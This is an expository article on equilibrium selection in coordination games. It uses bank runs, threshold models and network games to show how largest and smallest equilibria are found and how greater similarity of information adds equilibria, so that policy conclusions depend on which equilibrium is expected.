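# Equilibrium selection in coordination games, and why policy conclusions depend on which equilibrium is expected

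## Coordination games and why they have several equilibria

In a coordination game, an action becomes more attractive to each person as more people take it. Withdrawing savings from a bank is the standard example; selling a currency under pressure and joining a protest are others. Such games often have more than one stable outcome. Either nobody runs on the bank or everybody does, and in both cases each depositor acts sensibly given what the rest are doing. Equilibrium selection is the part of game theory that deals with which outcome to expect. It matters for policy because a measure that helps under one outcome can be useless or harmful under another.

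### Games, best replies and equilibria

A game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A strategy is a player's plan of action, which in the simplest games is just one action. A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff given what the others do, and a dominant action is a best reply to anything the others might do. An equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash) is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. Nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but an equilibrium can still be bad for everyone if escaping it requires several players to change together.

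The definition does not guarantee a single equilibrium. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) develops into a game with four floors. Each wants only to be where the other is, so meeting on any of the four floors is an equilibrium. Although the couple have no conflict of interest, they can still miss each other, because each has to guess what the other will guess.

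Economists use "coordination game" in a wider sense, which requires only that a player's gain from an action rises (or at least does not fall) as more of the others take it. They call this property strategic complementarity, and it can hold even when the players' interests do not coincide. The simplest such game is a threshold game, in which each player either acts or does not, and acts exactly when enough others do.

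### Two depositors and a bank

The simplest useful model of a bank run has two depositors. Each decides whether to stay or run without seeing the other's choice. A depositor who runs gets 0 whatever the other does. A depositor who stays gets θ if the other stays and θ − 1 if the other runs, where θ is the bank's strength. In each cell below, the first payoff belongs to the depositor who picks the row.

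| | Other stays | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay** | θ, θ | θ − 1, 0 |
| **Run** | 0, θ − 1 | 0, 0 |

*Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) uses this game to study what happens when depositors' information becomes more alike. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) uses the same numbers in a story about two investors and credits the example to Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme.

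Suppose for now that both depositors know θ. If θ is below 0, a depositor who stays loses money even if the other stays, so running is dominant. If θ is above 1, a depositor who stays makes money even if the other runs, so staying is dominant. In these two ranges, called the dominance regions, we can predict what depositors will do without a theory of what they expect of each other.

When θ is between 0 and 1, a depositor's best reply depends on what the other does. If the other stays, staying pays θ, which is more than the 0 from running. If the other runs, staying pays θ − 1, which is less than 0, so running is better. Both staying and both running are therefore equilibria. One staying while the other runs is not, since each would want to switch. If θ = 0.7, for example, each depositor gets 0.7 when both stay and 0 when both run, and a depositor who stays while the other runs gets −0.3.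 Both depositors would prefer that both stay, but neither can bring this about alone.

How confident does a depositor have to be in order to stay? Let p be the chance she gives to the other staying. Staying then pays, on average,

p × θ + (1 − p) × (θ − 1) = θ − (1 − p).

This is at least 0 exactly when p is at least 1 − θ, the critical belief. With θ = 0.7, she stays if she thinks the chance that the other will stay is at least 0.3. With θ = 0.2, that chance must be at least 0.8. So although the equilibria are the same throughout the middle range, a stronger bank there can survive more distrust. A depositor who has no idea what the other will do, and puts the chance at one half, stays when θ is at least 0.5. The selection rule known as risk dominance starts from this case.

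In a third equilibrium, each depositor randomises, staying with probability 1 − θ, which leaves the other indifferent between staying and withdrawing. This equilibrium is hard to take seriously as a prediction. Depositors would stay 30% of the time at θ = 0.7 but only 10% at θ = 0.9, so a stronger bank would suffer more withdrawals. And if either depositor thought the other even slightly more likely to stay than 1 − θ, she would stay for certain. Basak and colleagues consider only equilibria without randomising, as does most of the work on bank runs discussed below.

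The two-person game extends easily to a large population. In Morris and Shin's version, the payoff from staying is θ − 1 plus the share of the others who stay. A depositor who knew that share would stay exactly when it was at least 1 − θ, so this is a threshold game. At θ = 0.7, for example, she would stay if at least 30% of the others did.

### Self-fulfilling runs on sound banks

In the payoffs above, one depositor's withdrawal hurts the other by assumption. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, derived this effect from the function of banks. People do not know in advance when they will need their money, while productive investments take time and pay poorly if stopped early. A bank can pool many people's savings, promise those who withdraw early more than the early value of the investment, and fund this from the returns of those who can wait. Diamond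 (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example. One hundred depositors put in 1 each, and the bank's investment returns 2 per unit if left alone but only 1 if stopped early. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money early. The bank offers 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and expects to pay 1.813 to those who wait. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank liquidates 32 units, the other 68 grow to 136, and each of the 75 who waited gets 1.813. Waiting is then the best reply. But if everyone demands 1.28, the bank owes 128 and has only 100. It can pay only 78 depositors in full, and anyone who waited would get nothing. A patient depositor is better off withdrawing once she expects more than 56.25% of depositors to withdraw.

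This bank's investments carry no risk. It is vulnerable to runs because it promises depositors more on demand than it could raise at once, and that promise is also the service it provides. A bank that offered only 1 for early withdrawal would be safe from runs, but its depositors would do no better than if they held the investment themselves.

On this account, a change in expectations starts the run. Diamond and Dybvig list a bad earnings report, a run at another bank and even sunspots as possible triggers, none of which need be related to the bank's condition. Diamond adds that leaving the calm equilibrium takes a large shift in beliefs, so the trigger has to be something that nearly all depositors see and believe that others see. A newspaper story about the bank's troubles could start a run even if many readers knew it was false, because they might still expect others to withdraw.

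The full model is slightly more complex than the two-depositor game. Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, point out that the incentive to withdraw rises with the number of other people withdrawing only until the bank goes bankrupt. After that, additional runners compete for the same money, and the advantage of running shrinks. This makes some proofs harder but does not remove either equilibrium.

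A more serious doubt is whether sound banks often fail in this way. Correia, Luck and Verner review the evidence in *Bank Failures* (2026) and find that failures, with or without runs, almost always go together with poor fundamentals. Before deposit insurance, runs commonly triggered the failure of banks that were already insolvent. Correia and colleagues report that strong banks rarely failed after runs, because other banks helped them, investors put in equity, or the banks suspended withdrawals or publicly signaled their strength. In *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (2026), the three economists conclude that the findings temper the view that small shocks can tip a bank into a bad equilibrium.

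In terms of the two-depositor game, many of the failed banks probably had θ below 0, where running is dominant and equilibrium selection doesn't arise. The middle range is therefore less important as an explanation of bank failures, though some banks still fall within it. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog, reports that runs are considerably more likely at weak banks but can also occur at strong ones. A suspension of withdrawals that saves a strong bank changes the game its depositors are playing, which is the kind of change Diamond and Dybvig analysed.

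### The same structure elsewhere

Currency attacks have the same structure. In the version Yildiz teaches at MIT in *Global Games*, each speculator can pay a fixed cost to bet against a currency whose exchange rate the government has pegged. The bet pays off only if the government abandons the peg, which it does when a large enough share of speculators attack. If the economy is very weak, the peg falls even without an attack, and if it is very strong, the peg survives even if everyone attacks. In between, all attacking and none attacking are both equilibria.

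Basak and colleagues list further applications, including protests, the adoption of new technology and the reporting of sexual misconduct. A firm gains more from investing in a new technology when other firms invest too. In these cases policymakers usually worry that too few people will act, whereas with bank runs and currency attacks they worry that too many will, though the mathematics is the same. Lenders to an ordinary company can also run. Diamond and Dybvig observed that a lender who expects the others not to renew their short-term loans may do best to refuse as well, even if the company would be solvent if everyone renewed.

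### What depositors know about the bank and about each other

So far both depositors have known θ. In reality each has some private impression of the bank, which game theorists call a signal. A strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to every signal the player might see. In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, the action assigned to each signal must be a best reply given what the player, having seen that signal, believes about the bank and about the other player's signal. The joint probability distribution of the players' signals is the game's information structure.

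The critical belief works as before, except that it now depends on a depositor's expected value of θ. She stays when that value is at least the probability she assigns to the other depositor running. She is therefore uncertain about both the bank and the other depositor, and she learns about both from her signal.

A coordination game can still have several equilibria when players receive private signals. Basak and colleagues let θ take the values 3/2, 1/2 and −1/2, with a signal for each value. The signals are accurate enough that a depositor with the high signal stays and one with the low signal runs, whatever the other does. Only a depositor with the middle signal needs to consider what the other will do. Suppose good and bad news are symmetric, so that she expects θ to be 1/2 and thinks the other is as likely to have the high signal as the low one. If she expects depositors with the middle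 signal to stay, the other will run only with the low signal, which has a probability of at most one half, so she stays too. If she expects them to run, the other will stay only with the high signal, which also has a probability of at most one half, so she runs. There is therefore one equilibrium in which depositors with the middle signal stay and another in which they run. The theory of global games studies a different arrangement of small private errors, which can leave only one equilibrium.

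When behaviour depends on beliefs about other people's signals, it also depends on beliefs about their beliefs. Morris and Shin trace this point to John Harsanyi's work of the late 1960s. This is why the distinction between mutual and common knowledge matters. A fact is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end.

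The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the gap with a barbecue. Suppose two diners both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so each already knows that at least one person is messy, and neither does anything. The cook then announces that at least one person is messy, rings a bell, and says he will keep ringing it until everyone with sauce on their face has wiped it off. Neither moves at the first ring. Each then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen nobody messy, realized the announcement was about them, and reached for a napkin at once. Both wipe their faces at the second ring. Both diners already knew what the cook announced, but the announcement let each know that the other knew it too.

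Depositors may run on a bank that they both know is sound if each doubts that the other knows it. Suppose both know that the bank's strength, θ, is 0.7, but each thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the other has heard the bank is insolvent and will run for that reason. The expected payoff from staying is then 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so both run. A public statement that made θ common knowledge would remove this reason for running, but a run would still be an equilibrium, because at θ = 0.7 each depositor should still run if she expects the other to.

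### Two outcomes and one policy

Some policies work without anyone having to predict which equilibrium people will play. Suppose the government promises that if one depositor stays and the other runs, it will pay the one who stays the 1 she loses. She then gets θ whatever the other does, so staying is dominant at any θ above 0, and the run equilibrium in the middle range disappears. Since nobody runs in that range, the government never has to pay. Diamond and Dybvig made this case for deposit insurance in their own model, where the government also never has to pay if its promise is credible. But they warned that once banks can choose how much risk to take, insurance can distort that choice.

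Most policies leave both equilibria in place. Suppose a regulator raises a bank's strength from 0.6 to 0.8 by making it hold more capital. The critical belief falls from 0.4 to 0.2, but both staying and both running remain equilibria. An analyst who always expects calm will predict no change in withdrawals, and so will one who always expects a run. An analyst who thinks that depositors typically give each other a 0.3 chance of staying will predict that the measure stops the run. All three agree about the payoffs and the definition of equilibrium, but neither determines which equilibrium to expect, so their predictions can differ.

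The same gap affects Diamond and Dybvig's model of banking. Goldstein and Pauzner note that banks in this model make people better off in one equilibrium and worse off in the other, so one cannot use it to judge whether banks are good overall without some idea of how likely each equilibrium is. Morris and Shin attribute this difficulty to the lack of an explanation for where the initial beliefs come from.

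When a model permits two outcomes, one way to evaluate a policy is to adopt a rule for predicting which equilibrium people will play and defend that rule. A more cautious way is to examine the whole range of equilibria. The coordination games considered here have an equilibrium in which the most people run and one in which the fewest do, and an analyst can ask how a policy changes each before taking a view on which to expect.

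## The largest and smallest equilibria, and how to find them

Every coordination game has a largest and a smallest equilibrium. In a bank run, for example, a depositor who runs in at least one equilibrium also runs in the largest, and a depositor who runs in the smallest runs in all of them. If the largest and smallest are the same, the game has only one equilibrium. Both are easy to find, even in games with too many players for anyone to list every equilibrium.

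### Why the extremes exist

In a threshold game with any number of depositors, let f(R) be the set of depositors who would want to run if the members of a group R were running. In an equilibrium, the people who run are exactly the people who want to, so f(R) = R, which makes R a fixed point of f. Because this is a coordination game, adding people to R can add people to f(R) but never remove any. The logician Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that such a function has a largest and a smallest fixed point if it acts on a complete lattice, which is an ordered set where every collection of elements has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. The groups of depositors, ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice because any collection of groups has a union and an intersection.

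The proof is short for threshold games. A group is self-supporting if each member would want to run given that the rest of the group runs. Merging self-supporting groups produces another one, because every member sees at least as many others running as before. Let M be the group formed by merging all of them. Nobody outside M wants to run, since adding that person would make a larger self-supporting group, and M already contains every such group. M is therefore an equilibrium. It is also the largest, because the runners in any equilibrium form a self-supporting group and so belong to M. A mirror-image argument, using groups that no outsider wants to join, gives the smallest equilibrium.

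The result also covers games in which players choose a level, such as a price or an amount of effort, as long as each player gains more from going higher when the others go higher. Economists call these supermodular games. *Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) credits Donald Topkis with showing in 1979 that these games have a largest and a smallest equilibrium. *Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) lists arms races, technology adoption and some versions of Diamond and Dybvig's bank model as examples.

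Later work by Vives and by Zhou established that the equilibria form a complete lattice. Two equilibria may not be comparable, because some people act only in one and others only in the other, but the lattice result guarantees that there is a largest equilibrium contained in both. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary 2026) gives an example with six people on a network, each of whom acts when more than 60% of their neighbours do. Person 2 is linked to 3, 4 and 6, person 4 is also linked to 5, and person 6 is also linked to 1. Nobody acting and everybody acting are both equilibria. There is also an equilibrium in which only 2, 3, 4 and 5 act, and another in which only 1, 2, 3 and 6 act. Only 2 and 3 act in both of these. If they were the only people acting, person 2 would have just one active neighbour out of three and would stop, and then 3 would stop too. The largest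 equilibrium contained in both is therefore the one in which nobody acts.

### Dropping out and joining in

To find the largest-run equilibrium, we start with everyone running and remove anyone who would rather stay, given who else is running. We repeat this until nobody still running would rather stay. To find the smallest-run equilibrium, we start with nobody running and add anyone who would rather run, given who else is running, until nobody else wants to join.

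In both procedures, each person changes their choice at most once. A depositor who drops out because too few others are running won't want to return once even fewer are. With n people, each procedure therefore ends after at most n changes, and Neary shows that their order doesn't affect the result. Ten depositors can form 1,024 groups of runners, but neither procedure takes more than ten changes.

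The sociologist Mark Granovetter made this kind of reasoning famous in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Suppose ten depositors have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If nobody is running at first, the depositor with threshold 0 runs, which brings in the one with threshold 1, and then the one with threshold 2. The process stops there, because three people are running and everyone else needs at least four. If everyone is running at first, each depositor sees nine others running and nobody needs more than nine, so nobody drops out. The smallest equilibrium therefore has three runners and the largest has ten.

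There are no other equilibria. If the number of runners equals some depositor's threshold, that depositor wants to change her decision. If she is staying, she sees enough people running to want to join them. If she is running, she sees one too few others running and wants to stop. Every number from 0 to 9 except 3 is some depositor's threshold, so only 3 and 10 can be equilibria.

If one of the two thresholds of 4 drops to 3, the average threshold falls only from 4.6 to 4.5, but the run no longer stops at three depositors. Instead, all ten depositors run, and that is now the only equilibrium.

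The largest-run equilibrium can be just as fragile. If, under the original thresholds, one of the depositors with threshold 4 becomes fully insured and so never runs, the depositor who needs nine others can count on at most eight and drops out. That leaves too few for the depositor who needs eight, and so on down to the remaining depositor with threshold 4. Only three people still run. Insuring one depositor has removed the full run, although that depositor was far from the most hesitant of the ten.

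Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually all 100 riot. If a person with threshold 2 replaces the one with threshold 1, only one person riots. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker, though the two crowds are almost identical. He concludes that outcomes are a poor guide to what individuals wanted.

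But all 100 people rioting is still an equilibrium in the altered crowd, since each would see 99 others rioting and nobody's threshold is higher than that. Granovetter's prediction of one rioter depends on the crowd starting out calm. In his general model, if r(t) is the share of people acting at time t and F(x) is the share with thresholds of at most x, then r(t+1) = F(r(t)). Starting from zero, this process stops at the first point where F(r) = r, which is the smallest equilibrium. The assumption of a calm start therefore acts as a selection rule, which suits a crowd that gathers peacefully but is harder to defend for depositors who have all just read the same alarming story.

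The smallest equilibrium can also jump when the average threshold stays the same. Granovetter considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters gradually climbs to about six, but just beyond that point it jumps to nearly 100.

### Finding the extremes on a network

People often respond to their friends or business partners and not to everyone. *Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2024) adapts the two procedures to this case using the k-core from network theory, which is the largest part of a network in which everyone has at least k links to others in that part. We find it by deleting everyone with fewer than k links, then everyone who now has too few, and so on until everyone left has at least k. If each person acts when at least k neighbours act, this deletion process is the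 dropping-out procedure, and the k-core is the largest equilibrium.

When thresholds differ, Langtry and colleagues rescale the network by dividing the strength of each person's links by that person's threshold. Everyone then needs active links with a total strength of at least 1, so the 1-core of the rescaled network gives the largest equilibrium. Langtry and colleagues also link anyone who would act whatever their neighbours did to a fictitious person who always acts.

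The same algorithm finds the smallest equilibrium when it is applied to holding back instead of acting. If a person has ten neighbours and acts only when more than three of them act, that person holds back when at least seven hold back. The algorithm finds the largest group of people who can all hold back together. In the smallest equilibrium, this group holds back and everyone else acts.

Langtry and colleagues also give a reason to take each extreme seriously. Suppose that everyone strictly benefits when others act, as when more people join a communication network. The largest equilibrium is then better for everyone than any other. It is also the only coalition-proof one, meaning that no group could agree on a change that benefits all its members and that no smaller group within it would then want to break. And if people move one after another, each seeing the earlier choices and anticipating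 the later ones, they reach the largest equilibrium whatever the order. These three results are not fully independent. As Langtry and colleagues acknowledge, each assumes away coordination failure, the first by letting a planner choose, the second by letting people make agreements, and the third by letting early movers lead.

The case for the smallest equilibrium rests on the opposite assumption. If nobody acts at first and people respond only to what their neighbours are currently doing, without making agreements or looking ahead, they reach the smallest equilibrium and stop there. Langtry and colleagues suggest that this starting point suits a newly available action, such as using a new technology.

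### Largest in which action?

Applying these results to banks requires checking which action they count. If we count the depositors who stay instead of those who run, the largest equilibrium becomes the smallest and vice versa. Neary (2026) points out in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* that relabelling actions renames the equilibria but does not create or destroy any. The game also remains a coordination game as long as we relabel the actions for every player. If we relabel them for only one of two linked players, each will seem to want to do the opposite of what the other does.

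Joining a communication network benefits the other users, but running on a bank harms the other depositors, so staying is the action that corresponds to joining. When depositors can make agreements, the argument from coalition-proofness therefore favours the smallest-run equilibrium, in which the most people stay. Step-by-step adjustment from no action also has different results in the two settings. A technology that nobody uses yet may never catch on, even if everyone would gain from it, whereas depositors who start with nobody running reach their best equilibrium.

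Not every coordination game has an equilibrium that is best for everyone. Milgrom and Roberts show that when some players gain from the others' action and some lose, the first group can prefer the largest equilibrium and the second the smallest. For example, users poorly served by an old technology may prefer the equilibrium with the most switching, while those it served well prefer the one with the least.

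### Private signals and cutoffs

When depositors have private signals, one strategy is larger than another if it involves running on more signals. The largest and smallest equilibria still exist, because adding private information about payoffs to a supermodular game gives another supermodular game, a result Milgrom and Roberts credit to Vives. The procedures also work as before. The one for the largest-run equilibrium starts with everyone running on every signal, and then removes the signals on which a depositor would rather stay.

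In the three-signal example from the previous section, the procedure that starts from everyone running stops after one step, which removes running on the high signal. Starting from nobody running, it also stops after one step, which adds running on the low signal. The example's two equilibria are therefore its largest and smallest. Both are cutoff strategies, in which a depositor runs on every signal below some level and on none above it.

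Van Zandt and Vives (2007), in *Monotone equilibria in Bayesian games of strategic complementarities*, give two general conditions under which the largest and smallest equilibria are in cutoff strategies when there are only two actions. The condition on payoffs is that better signals, a depositor's own or other people's, do not make running more attractive. The condition on beliefs is that a depositor with a better signal thinks it more likely that others have good signals too. Equilibria between the largest and smallest need not be in cutoff strategies, even when both conditions hold.

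The condition on beliefs can fail, for example, if a slightly better signal usually reaches a depositor when the others have received terrible news. She might then run after the better signal and stay after the worse one, because she cares about what the others will do as well as about the bank. The largest and smallest equilibria would still exist, but a single cutoff might not describe either one. Cutoffs make it much easier to study how these equilibria change as depositors' information becomes more alike, because an analyst only has to follow one number for each.

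The largest and smallest equilibria can also coincide, leaving only one equilibrium. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) proves that this happens in games with a continuous range of actions when the players' influence on one another's best replies is weak enough. Bank runs are difficult to analyze because that influence is strong.

### What happens when incentives change

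Suppose a bank becomes weaker, so that running becomes more attractive to every depositor whatever the others do. If we repeat the two procedures, anyone who would have run at a given step before still does, so the largest and smallest equilibria each have at least as many runners as before. Milgrom and Roberts proved this for supermodular games in general.

Equilibria in the middle can move the other way. In a large population whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, solving F(r) = r gives three equilibria, with about 0.8%, 14.4% and practically 100% of people running. If everyone becomes slightly readier to run, so that the mean falls to 24%, the smallest equilibrium rises to 1.1% and the largest stays near 100%, but the middle one falls to 12.5%. An analyst who always expected the middle equilibrium would conclude that making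 people readier to run reduces the share who run.

That conclusion is hard to believe, because the middle equilibrium is unstable. If 14.4% of people were running when the mean fell, more than 14.4% would now want to run, and the run would grow until it included nearly everyone. Vives and Vravosinos report a general result by Federico Echenique that if a prediction changes continuously with incentives but sometimes in the wrong direction, it must involve unstable equilibria. The randomised equilibrium of the two-depositor game also moves in the wrong direction, because a stronger bank has more withdrawals.

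The theory predicts which way the largest and smallest equilibria move, but not how far. In one of the networks that Langtry and colleagues study, reducing the strength of the link between two people from 2 to 1 has no effect on the largest equilibrium, but reducing it to 0.98 makes three people stop acting. A small change may affect nobody or almost everybody. Each person either switches completely or not at all, so the effect need not fade as it passes from one person to the next.

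### Bounds on behaviour

The smallest and largest equilibria limit what people will do even if they are not in equilibrium. In the ten-depositor example, a depositor with threshold 0 should run whatever happens. A depositor with threshold 1 who realises this should run too, and so should one with threshold 2 who can follow both steps. This reasoning settles what three of the ten will do and leaves the other seven free to run or stay. Milgrom and Roberts proved that, in any supermodular game, repeatedly ruling out choices that are always worse than another choice leaves only behaviour between the smallest and largest equilibria. They also showed that many kinds of learning from experience eventually lead people into the same range.

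The range may be too wide to be useful, as Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge. In the two-depositor game with θ between 0 and 1, it runs from nobody running to everybody running, so it excludes nothing. We also shouldn't expect behaviour to settle at one end. In *Coordination problems on networks revisited*, Dall'Asta (2021) used methods from statistical physics and found that, on large random networks, the number of equilibria between the extremes can grow exponentially with the number of people. People who simply respond to their neighbours can get stuck in an equilibrium with little or moderate coordination.

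Knowing where people start can narrow the range of equilibria they can reach. In Neary's six-person network, suppose people 2, 4, 5 and 6 act at first. If person 1 is the first to reconsider, she joins in and everyone ends up acting. If person 6 reconsiders first, he stops, and after that neither he nor person 1 will act. Neary finds the lowest equilibrium that people can reach from a given start by letting them first drop out and then join in, and the highest by reversing the order. As people respond to one another, this range can shrink but never widen.

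The range between the smallest and largest equilibria can be enough to choose between policies. Wang (2024), in *Robust Network Targeting with Multiple Nash Equilibria*, studied which households to target to raise the take-up of microfinance in Indian villages. In the 16 villages where households' decisions reinforced each other, the model's worst equilibrium under Wang's targeting rule had higher take-up than the best equilibrium under the rule the programme's organisers had used. In the model, Wang's rule therefore gives higher take-up whichever equilibrium the households play. When the ranges overlap, a planner can choose the policy whose worst equilibrium is better, or assume a selection rule. Wang warns that a selection rule that matched behaviour before a policy may not match it afterwards, because the policy itself can change which equilibrium people play.

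## What it means for information to become more similar

Recommendation algorithms steer people with similar interests towards the same posts and videos, so what one person has read becomes a better guide to what others have read. Basak and colleagues say this was arguably responsible for the run on Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank with many start-up customers. Axios reported in *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) that depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, after influential members of the start-up community spread panic on Twitter. In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) found that attention on Twitter worsened the stress on banks that month, but negative sentiment did not.

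In this episode, depositors came to read the same posts, but they may also have learned something new about the bank, which could be a reason to run even for someone who ignores what others do. To isolate the effect of reading the same posts, Basak and colleagues keep each signal as likely as before in every state of the bank, so a depositor draws the same conclusions about the bank from her own signal. Only the joint distribution of signals changes, which changes what she can infer from her signal about other people's signals.

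Some recommendation systems may work roughly like this. *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) uses simulations to measure separately how much consumption differs between users and how varied each user's own consumption is. Algorithms based on past behaviour mainly affected the differences between users. Both measures track variety rather than accuracy, so each user's information could still have become better or worse.

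### Why correlation is the wrong measure

Correlation can be a misleading measure of how alike two people's signals are, though it seems the obvious one. Basak and colleagues show this with the two-depositor game, and a version with simpler numbers illustrates the same point.

As in the earlier three-signal example, depositors with the low signal always run and those with the high signal always stay, so only those with the middle signal have a real choice. Game theorists call a player with a particular signal a type. In a middle type's payoffs, x, which lies between 0 and 1, now replaces θ, so her critical belief is 1 − x. Middle types run in the largest-run equilibrium and stay in the smallest-run one.

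In structure G, the two signals are independent and each value of a signal has probability 1/3, so every pair of values has probability 4/36. Structure C shifts some of this probability between pairs. The table shows each pair's probability in thirty-sixths, with G before the arrow and C after it.

| | Other low | Other middle | Other high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 4 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 3 |
| **Middle** | 4 → 5 | 4 → 2 | 4 → 5 |
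| **High** | 4 → 3 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 4 |

Each row still sums to 12, so each depositor sees each signal as often as before. If we score the signals as −1, 0 and 1, the correlation rises from 0 to 1/12. But a middle type is now less likely to meet another middle type, and her chance of meeting a high type rises from 0.333 to 0.417.

Suppose x = 0.6, so that a middle type stays if the other player will stay with probability at least 0.4. In the equilibrium with the largest run, only high types stay. Under G, a middle type meets a high type with probability 0.333, so she runs and the equilibrium holds. Under C, that probability is 0.417, so she stays and the equilibrium disappears. Raising the correlation therefore removes the worst outcome when x = 0.6, but it removes the best outcome when x = 0.4. A middle type then stays only if the other player will stay with probability at least 0.6. Even if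 all other middle types stay, this probability falls from 0.667 under G to 0.583 under C, so she runs.

Correlation combines all pairs of signals into one number, and it rises here partly because low types meet high types less often. The equilibria depend only on what middle types believe, since low and high types' choices don't depend on what they expect others to do. Under C, a low type is more likely than before to meet a low or middle type (0.75 instead of 0.667), while a middle type is less likely to (0.583 instead of 0.667). A measure that averages over types can therefore hide the change in middle types' beliefs.

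More sophisticated measures have the same problem. The working paper *Beyond correlation* argues that economic objectives rarely justify measuring interdependence by correlation, and proposes comparing the expected values of functions that treat the variables as complements. *Increasing Interdependence of Multivariate Distributions* (Meyer and Strulovici, 2011) examines five ways of ranking interdependence, including one of this kind, and reports that they are equivalent for two variables. All five rank C above G.

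### Concentration along the diagonal

Basak and colleagues define similarity directly in terms of each type's beliefs. Let P(t | s) be the chance that another player has signal t, given that one's own signal is s. Structure F is higher than structure G in the CAD order, short for "concentration along the diagonal", if each player sees each signal equally often under both and, for every signal s,

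P(s | s) is at least as high under F as under G, and

P(t | s) is no higher under F than under G, for every t other than s.

The name refers to the diagonal of a table like the one above, where both players have the same signal. Equivalently, for any group of signals that includes a player's own, she thinks it at least as likely under the CAD-higher structure as under the lower one that another player's signal is also in the group.

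For example, suppose two depositors see the same post with probability 0.4 and separately drawn posts with probability 0.6. Each post is equally likely to be alarming (the low signal), neutral (the middle signal) or reassuring (the high signal). Neither depositor knows whether the other has seen the same post. Given one depositor's signal, the other has the same signal with probability 0.4 + 0.6/3 = 0.6, and each of the two different signals with probability 0.2. Call this structure F. Under G all these probabilities are 1/3, so F is CAD-higher than G.

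C is not CAD-higher than G, because a middle type is less likely to meet her own signal under C. G is not CAD-higher than C either, because a low type is more likely to meet a high type under G. The order leaves many pairs of structures unranked because it requires every type's beliefs to move in the right direction.

For two players, CAD is equivalent to an order that Meyer developed in *Interdependence in Multivariate Distributions* (1990) to study inequality under uncertainty. The order can be built from moves that shift probability between cells. Each move picks two signals, takes the same probability from each of the two cells where the players have different signals of those two, and adds that amount to each of the two cells where both have the same one. Three such moves of 2/45, one for each pair of signals, turn G into F.

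In the bank run, suppose a middle type assigns probability m to the other player also being a middle type, and thinks low and high types are equally likely. The largest-run equilibrium, where middle types run, exists when x is at most (1 + m)/2. The smallest-run equilibrium, where they stay, exists when x is at least (1 − m)/2. Both therefore exist when x is between (1 − m)/2 and (1 + m)/2, a range of width m.

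| Structure | Correlation | Middle type meets a middle type | Both equilibria exist for x from |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 to 0.667 |
| C | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.417 to 0.583 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

The same problem arises when the signals are related in a more natural way than in C, where a middle type rarely meets another middle type. Shifting probability from F in the same pattern as before can give a middle type chances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of meeting low, middle and high types, and a low type chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (the reverse for a high type). People with better signals now always expect others to have better signals too. The correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.5, yet the range of x with both equilibria shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.7.

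The CAD order also depends on what counts as a different signal. If we treated two wordings of the same alarming message as separate signals, two depositors who read different wordings would count as dissimilar, though they had learned the same thing. Basak and colleagues rule this out by requiring different signals to have different consequences for payoffs.

### More similarity, more equilibria

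The main theorem concerns coordination games in which a player's gain from acting is

a(s) + b(s) × (number of others who act),

where s is her own signal and b(s) is never negative. Payoffs are therefore linear in the number of others acting. The theorem covers symmetric equilibria in pure strategies, in which everyone follows the same rule from signals to actions and nobody randomises.

Basak and colleagues prove that if F is CAD-higher than G, every equilibrium under G is also an equilibrium under F, in every game of this kind. The largest equilibrium therefore has at least as much expected participation under F as under G, and the smallest has at most as much. Conversely, if any one of these three properties holds in every such game, F must be CAD-higher than G.

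Equilibria survive when information becomes more similar because each depositor has at least as much reason as before to do what she was already doing. In an equilibrium where depositors run if their signals fall in a certain group and stay otherwise, a depositor whose signal is in the group now expects more of the others to be in it too, so running becomes more attractive. Likewise, a depositor whose signal is outside the group expects more of the others to be outside it, so staying becomes more attractive.

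For the converse, suppose F is not CAD-higher. Then some type s is less likely under F than under G to meet others in some group K that contains s. We can choose payoffs so that types outside K never run, the other types in K always run, and type s is indifferent under G when everyone in K runs. Under F, type s expects fewer people to run with her, so she stays and the largest-run equilibrium shrinks. The bank example with x = 2/3 is such a game, because if all low and middle types run, a middle type is indifferent under G but strictly prefers to stay under C. The proof for the smallest equilibrium works the same way.

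The converse applies to all games of this kind taken together. In a particular game, a structure that is not CAD-higher can still add equilibria.

Moving from G to F never removes an equilibrium, but it can add one. At x = 0.7, middle types stay in the only equilibrium under G, but F adds one in which they run. At x = 0.3, they run in the only equilibrium under G, but F adds one in which they stay. Whether a regulator should welcome greater similarity therefore depends on which equilibrium she expects.

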